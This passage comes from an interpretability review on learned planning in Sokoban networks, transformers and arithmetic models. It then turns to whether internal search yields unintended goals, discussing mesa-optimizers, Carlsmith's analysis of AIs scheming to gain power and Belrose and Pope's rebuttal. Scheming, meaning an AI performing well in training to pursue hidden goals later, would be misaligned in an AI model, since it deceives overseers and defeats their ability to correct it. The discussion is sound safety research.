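| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly that there is a target here |
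| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

Some of the movement channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then moves to a short-term channel.

The first three rows of the table contain 59 channels, which the researchers call path channels. To test these channels, the researchers erased what they had carried over from earlier computation and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. This lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not account for the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered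 the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network therefore depends on the path channels to keep a plan from one step to the next. The 10.5% also shows that the division is not clean, and the 21 unlabelled channels may matter in a few levels.

Editing the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

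### How a route grows and fails

Because the channels can be read directly, the researchers could look at the kernels that connect them and work out what each does to a route. The calculation has five parts:

1. **Starting points.** Kernels that read the board activate squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extension.** If "push right" is high on a square, one kernel raises it on the next square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another raises it on the square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channels for other directions, so routes tend to turn only when they cannot go straight.
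3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values that keep a route from running past them.
4. **Pruning.** If a route hits an obstacle, the negative value there spreads back along the route through the same extension kernels. This weakens the last few squares and allows another route to grow.
5. **Competition.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest one usually remains.

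Extending a route takes time because each layer can lengthen it by only about one square. On a 20 × 20 level, routes grew 7 to 10 squares from each end, the box and the target, within four steps. Two such routes can meet if the box and the target are 14 to 20 squares apart, which helps explain why working from both ends is useful.

The same level shows how pruning works. The route growing backward from the target reached a fork and went straight on, because the kernels for straight extension are stronger. It then ran into a wall, turned and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the route, and the other branch at the fork became active and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network tried to connect the two routes through the wall.

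They repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which the activation for part of a plan had suddenly dropped by more than half next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. They expected the second figure to be lower because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition and from rules of thumb for avoiding dead ends.

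Competition is easiest to see in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, so the network held two candidate futures at once. Within two steps, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. Setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero kept both routes active.

The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. The similarity among the five networks suggests that this design reliably learns this solution. The suppression between directions appeared within the first 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

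### Longer routes

If the kernels extend routes, strengthening them should help on levels larger than any in training. The network's output module fits only 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small read-out trained to predict the next move. With this change, the original network solved some larger levels, including winding corridors up to 15 × 15. It failed on every larger corridor and on versions of the 20 × 20 level enlarged to 30 × 30 and 40 × 40.

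The network had failed on the 40 × 40 level because a route's activation fades as the route gets longer, and training on small boards had not required the network to prevent this. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's activations by a constant, without further training, it solved the level.

The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level, and that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while the activations on other squares changed at random. The smaller value is more plausible because the appendix describes the experiment in detail.

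A simplified calculation shows why the constant matters. If each square passes 90% of its activation to the next, about 4% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 at each square raises the 90% to 108%, so the route no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 126%, and small errors grow along with the route. The real network also limits how large an activation can become, but the researchers still found that stronger scaling made the plan brittle and prevented the network from backing out of wrong routes.

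### What the score measures

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how many points an action will eventually bring. Positive activation spreads from the targets, negative activation spreads from obstacles, and the network picks the direction with the stronger activation. On this reading, the activations are scores for the network's options. But path activation differs from an estimate of points in several ways, and the experiments support some kinds of scoring much better than others.

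The Sokoban results best support scoring by feasibility. A route that ends at a wall loses its activation, and the agent drops it. When the researchers removed the sign that the route was blocked, the network kept the route. The activation therefore depends on how the future turns out and affects the choice, as the fourth and fifth claims require. However, this score only separates routes that work from routes that do not.

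When several routes work, the network does not choose between them by score. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's initial activations so that each route was missing only two squares. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so the longer route scores at least 0.6 points lower. The network still chose it, because its last stretch was straight and arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

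The network normally settles on short routes because they connect first. Breadth-first search, which explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away and so on, also finds the shortest path this way, without scoring each path. Sokoban networks probably find good routes by a similar process, with some distortions. For example, the kernels reinforce "down" more strongly than "right", so the network breaks some ties in favor of "down" for reasons unrelated to the puzzle.

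The network's own value output is the least likely source of the scores. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried and failed to train a probe to read a value for each plan. They also found no mechanism that compares values, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. In 2025, they suggested that the value output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, it depends on a plan the network has already formed. As in Leela, the value output does not feed into the choice of move.

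The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 2024 study probed for a value attached to each plan. The later analysis found that the same activations represent a route and determine whether the network keeps it, so there may be no separate value for a probe to detect. Routes also compete on individual squares, so the network never needs to rank complete plans. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but it differs from a search that gives every finished plan a total score.

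Levels with several boxes would be a harder test, because an open route for one box can make the level unsolvable by trapping another. The known mechanism explains how the network finds an open route, but it is less clear how the network accounts for the rest of the level. Extra thinking steps stop it from delivering the first box too early, which suggests that it considers the other boxes to some extent. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan unnecessarily.

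Researchers could build levels where a box has two equally long routes and only one of them traps a second box. Mirrored copies of each level would cancel out the network's preference for certain directions. If the network consistently dropped the harmful route before the agent moved, the route's activation would depend on its consequences for the whole level. If the network kept each route equally often, the activation would reflect only the route itself.

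### Finding paths in a transformer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, found a related method in a network whose only memory between runs is the text itself. They trained a six-layer transformer on trees of 16 points. The model receives a shuffled list of a tree's links, a start at the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and must write the path from start to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

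The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer combines the two ends of each link, and each of the remaining five layers can then climb one link towards the root, so a single forward pass covers up to five links. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on another tree that had the same point at that layer's distance above the goal. The model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five links, so the replaced outputs apparently identified the point and contained little else that mattered.

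*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why working backward from the goal is easier in a tree. A node can have several children but only one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. In Sokoban, a route from a target can branch just like a route from a box, and the network has to discard the routes that fail.

For longer paths, the transformer also climbs from other points in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them later. Replacing the partial paths with ones from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four links away and very little at five, but harmed performance considerably beyond that. The Sokoban network also builds several pieces of a route at once, but it can keep extending them in later steps.

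The transformer has one mechanism that resembles scoring. When the chains do not reach far enough, its last two layers raise the probability of points that are directly reachable from the current one and have further links below them. This improves the model's guess because a point with nothing below it is a dead end unless it is the goal. The check covers only one step ahead and does not test whether the branch leads to the goal. The task also never requires the model to choose between two successful paths, since a tree has only one path from the root to any goal.

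## From internal search to internal goals

AI safety researchers care whether a network searches internally because a search needs some standard for preferring one future to another. Developers don't write that standard into a trained network, and if training produced one, the network might work competently towards something they did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019, years before the first evidence of look-ahead in Leela.

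### The learned-optimizer argument

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, because it searches through possible parameters for those that do well on a base objective, such as matching the visit shares of Leela's external search. If the resulting network fits their definition of an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"). The criterion it uses to rank its own options is its mesa-objective. Their argument has five steps:

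1. On varied tasks, training favours networks that search for a good action over networks that store one for every situation.
2. A network that searches ranks its options by some criterion.
3. The network's behaviour aims at whatever scores well on that criterion, even in situations unlike those in training.
4. Training compares networks by their outputs and does not inspect the criterion.
5. Several criteria can lead to the same outputs in training, so the network may acquire one that its developers did not intend.

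Such a network would stay capable in an unfamiliar situation and use its capabilities for the wrong end.

A simple model supports the first step. Suppose training can apply P bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that itself applies x bits of selection in every situation uses up f(x) of training's bits. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so the total in each is

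(P − f(x)) / N + x

If each bit of internal search takes 100 bits of training and there are ten kinds of situation, adding one bit of search removes 10 bits of tuning from each kind, a net loss. With 1,000 kinds of situation, it removes only 0.1 bits from each, a net gain. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. They also expected most networks of the time to be collections of well-tuned heuristics, because developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it. They considered board games such as chess the main exception.

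For the last step, they imagine an agent trained where a lamp always turns on ten seconds after the agent presses a button, and never otherwise. If training rewards the agent when the lamp is on, it could learn either light or button presses as its goal, and it would press the button just as often in both cases. The difference would appear only where the button is broken or the lamp has another switch. Pursuing a substitute goal can also require less computation. People, for example, care directly about food and avoiding pain, so they do not have to calculate how a stubbed toe affects their number of descendants.

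The second step is true by definition, but the third is an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

The sharpest dispute about this assumption concerns the extreme case of scheming, in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether advanced AIs might do this. One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. Many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well for now, whereas few goals lead to good performance when pursued for their own sake, so training might seem more likely to produce a schemer. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the general form is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we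 have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Nearly all functions that fit those problems get most other sums wrong, yet the network generalised. They conclude that counting possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces.

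They also dispute the idea that there are goals to count. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goals are basic facts that explain its behaviour, and defend goal reductionism. On this second view, the AI learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people call the resulting pattern a goal if that describes it compactly. Belrose later explained that this part was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the counting argument.

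Belrose and Pope argue that an all-purpose planner that could pursue any goal would have to store information that is useless for its present one, and that networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. They also use an example from evolution. In a frog's surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at dots eat equally well. Belrose and Pope think evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and they see no hidden fact about the frog's real aim that it had to get right.

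Belrose and Pope's most relevant case is a hospital planning system that asks a language model for N operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The system searches with an explicit criterion, but they deny that it must have the goal of minimising lawsuits. Its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model proposes. If the model proposes blackmailing the administrator once in a million plans, a search over ten plans would include such a plan about 0.001% of the time, while a search over a million would include at least one about 63% of the time. The language model's proposals therefore restrict a large search much less than a small one.

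Belrose and Pope expect that even a very large search would not produce blackmail, because a classifier trained on past medical plans would give its best scores to something odder, such as staff who clean the operating room endlessly and never operate. This is a good argument against assuming that a network with an internal criterion will scheme to satisfy it in the outside world. It is weaker against the wider worry, because a hospital that never operates is still following a criterion that differs from what its designers wanted.

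### Goals without a goal slot

According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers who try to detect goals are similarly divided. Some attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, while others assume that goals are distinct internal states that a probe could measure.

Carlsmith takes seriously the idea that a network can have goals, but does not assume that they are stored separately from the rest of it. His report describes two extremes, "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed AI has a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, and changing what is in the slot redirects the engine. In a messy one, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to distinguish the goals from the capabilities.

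Carlsmith puts people somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. He expects AIs that handle very diverse tasks to need a general ability to work out how to reach a goal. He also expects the need for speed to favour habits, just as a bond trader with good instincts often beats one who reasons through every trade. Even somewhat superhuman AIs would then be partly messy. He does not find this reassuring, since people are messy and still seek power.

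Belrose and Pope's position is also compatible with the original worry. They say in a footnote that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. The agent that seeks lamplight and the one that seeks button presses would behave differently if the lamp broke, so by this standard they have different goals even though they behave the same way in training. Describing goals as patterns of behaviour does not make it easier to predict how an agent will behave outside training.

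Human planning also suggests that the pattern is not always a complete explanation. A person saving for a house turns down holidays because they have the house in mind, so a representation of the goal helps to explain the behaviour. Whether anything similar is true of trained networks depends on how the steps of the learned-optimizer argument work in actual cases.

### A criterion without a lasting goal

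The best-supported internal criteria in these networks are very local. The Sokoban network drops a route that runs into a wall, and Claude 3.5 Haiku activates words that fit a rhyme. If these count as criteria for ranking options, the learned-optimizer argument would make them the networks' goals, which is implausible. The rhyming features have no evident role once the poem is finished. A Sokoban network trained to push every box *off* its target would also need to know which routes are blocked, so finding that a network checks for walls tells us little about its goal.

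A defender could answer that local checks often serve a larger aim. A chess player checks whether a square is guarded because she wants to win. But the check looks the same whatever aim it serves, so researchers would have to find the larger aim separately.

An agent with a short horizon can still have a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay about looking for an explicit goal and an explicit process that optimizes it, treats far-sighted agents as more dangerous than near-sighted ones but not as more goal-directed. The internal difference can be a single number, the discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for every step the agent has to wait. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value, and with 0.99 it keeps about 61%.

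This is a fair warning about any network that adds up future rewards internally, since a small change could make it plan much further ahead. It applies less well to the rhyme features or the blocked routes, where researchers have found nothing that adds up rewards. Turning those into long-term planning would probably take new mechanisms.

### Reaching an end by heuristics

A network can also reliably reach an end without searching for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find which components matter when four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B kept 96% of its performance when the researchers fixed all but the important components at their average values.

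The model does this work with about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of them to simple rules. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Together, a few rules like this can determine the answer without any subtraction. If one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers from 140 to 160 and a third favours numbers that end in 8, only 158 fits all three.

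Interventions support this account. When the researchers switched off every neuron that followed a particular rule, accuracy on the sums the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. They could also prevent a particular answer by removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to it. The account has limits. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, and the models read whole numbers as single tokens, which rules out the column-by-column method taught at school.

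These models compare options in one sense, since they score every possible answer and choose the highest. But each score is a sum of contributions from separate rules, and the researchers found no mechanism that checks a candidate against the problem. The models produce right answers without an internal test of correctness. Leela's BT4 network behaves similarly when an irrelevant pawn stops it from choosing a checkmate.

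The example supports goal reductionism, because "trying to get the sum right" describes the models' behaviour and not any single part of them. It also weakens the hope in AI safety that researchers could show a network is harmless by showing that it does not search, since many heuristics can together produce an unwanted result as easily as a wanted one.

Heuristics adapt less well. Llama 3 8B gets some sums wrong, mostly because its neurons give too little support to the right answer, although on average more of them apply to those sums than to the ones it gets right. In an unfamiliar situation, a network like this would probably fail clumsily, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worry about one that stays skilled but no longer pursues the intended goal. Their model predicts that search becomes worthwhile as the number of situations grows, and a result about arithmetic on numbers up to 1,000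 is too narrow to refute that.

### A good plan that does not decide

Even if a network finds a good plan and rates it highly, something else may determine what it does. Leela's middle layers favour the right move in thousands of puzzles where its final output favours another. These results concern moves rather than complete plans with scores, but they show that useful results in a network's middle layers can fail to determine its output.

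Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "mesa-objective" for the criterion a network uses to choose, so under the learned-optimizer argument an evaluation that the network ignores is not a goal. This saves the argument but makes it harder to apply. Researchers who find an internal score for winning, for example, would have to show that it determines the network's choices across a wide range of situations, including ones where its habits favour a different choice. Otherwise, they might find a sensible goal in the network while its behaviour follows something else.

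The same uncertainty makes it unsafe to dismiss an evaluation because other factors usually outweigh it. Its influence may depend on the situation, and further training could strengthen it. The hospital system has a related problem, since its criterion determines the final choice but only part of the outcome.

### Correcting an unintended goal

There is good evidence that training can produce an unintended goal. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Its behaviour shows that it generalised in the wrong way, whether or not it searches or has "go right" stored anywhere.

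However, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent seek it. Countless strange policies would also have fitted the altered episodes, but the agent learned none of them, which again suggests that counting possible goals exaggerates the danger.

The fix required someone to know that the coin's position was the problem. Developers can vary the features they have thought of, but an agent in a richer environment may rely on features they haven't. More varied training would also do less against an AI that was scheming. Another commenter points out that an AI with almost any long-term goal could give the right answers throughout training if it understood that doing so served its goal, but accepts that the video-game agents are far from capable of this.

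### What learned look-ahead adds

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments but no examples, because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The look-ahead research makes the first part of their argument much less speculative. Leela and the Sokoban network learned to represent later moves during training, although no one had built in machinery for this. Belrose and Pope's account of AIs as bundles of context-triggered heuristics does not rule this out, but it gave little reason to expect plans that researchers can read and edit before the network acts on them.

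Finding a plan inside a network is not the same as finding a goal. The Sokoban network stores its routes in activations, where researchers can change them, but the goal of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the kernels that produce the routes. No one has found a stored description of the goal that could be swapped for another, such as keeping boxes away from targets. This looks more like Carlsmith's messy case than a goal slot. It is unclear whether a goal that exists only in the parameters would count as the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require.

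The case for internal goals is strongest when it doesn't depend on a dedicated goal slot or a counting argument. Developers want AIs that can handle long, unfamiliar tasks, where stored habits are least useful. If an AI plans its way through such tasks, something in it determines which outcomes its plans lead to, whether that is a single representation or a mixture of tendencies. Training tests whatever plays this role only in the training situations. Evidence that networks learn to plan without being designed to makes the first step of this argument more credible.

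The strongest case against inferring internal goals from internal search starts from the premise that networks plan. An internal criterion is one component among many, and the system's behavior in a new situation depends on how they interact. In the networks researchers have examined, the criteria are narrow and tied to the task, and some evaluations don't affect the result. Concluding that an AI would pursue one aim in every context would take a further argument, which evidence of look-ahead in board games and poems does not provide.

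The evidence on planning does not fully explain the gap between the two sides' probabilities. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, but only for an AI that is coherently goal-directed, somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained with ordinary methods on diverse, long tasks. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less, without assuming those conditions. If scheming required all of Carlsmith's conditions, the two estimates would agree only if at most about 0.4% of future AIs met them.

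Look-ahead research bears on that condition because it concerns how planning develops in networks. It has very little bearing on the 25%, which depends on what an AI that already has goals would do during training. Carlsmith suspects that scheming may need a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than most tasks do, because the AI would have to drop its good habits whenever its calculation about power no longer favored them. A network that chooses a rhyme a line ahead does not show this kind of goal-directedness.
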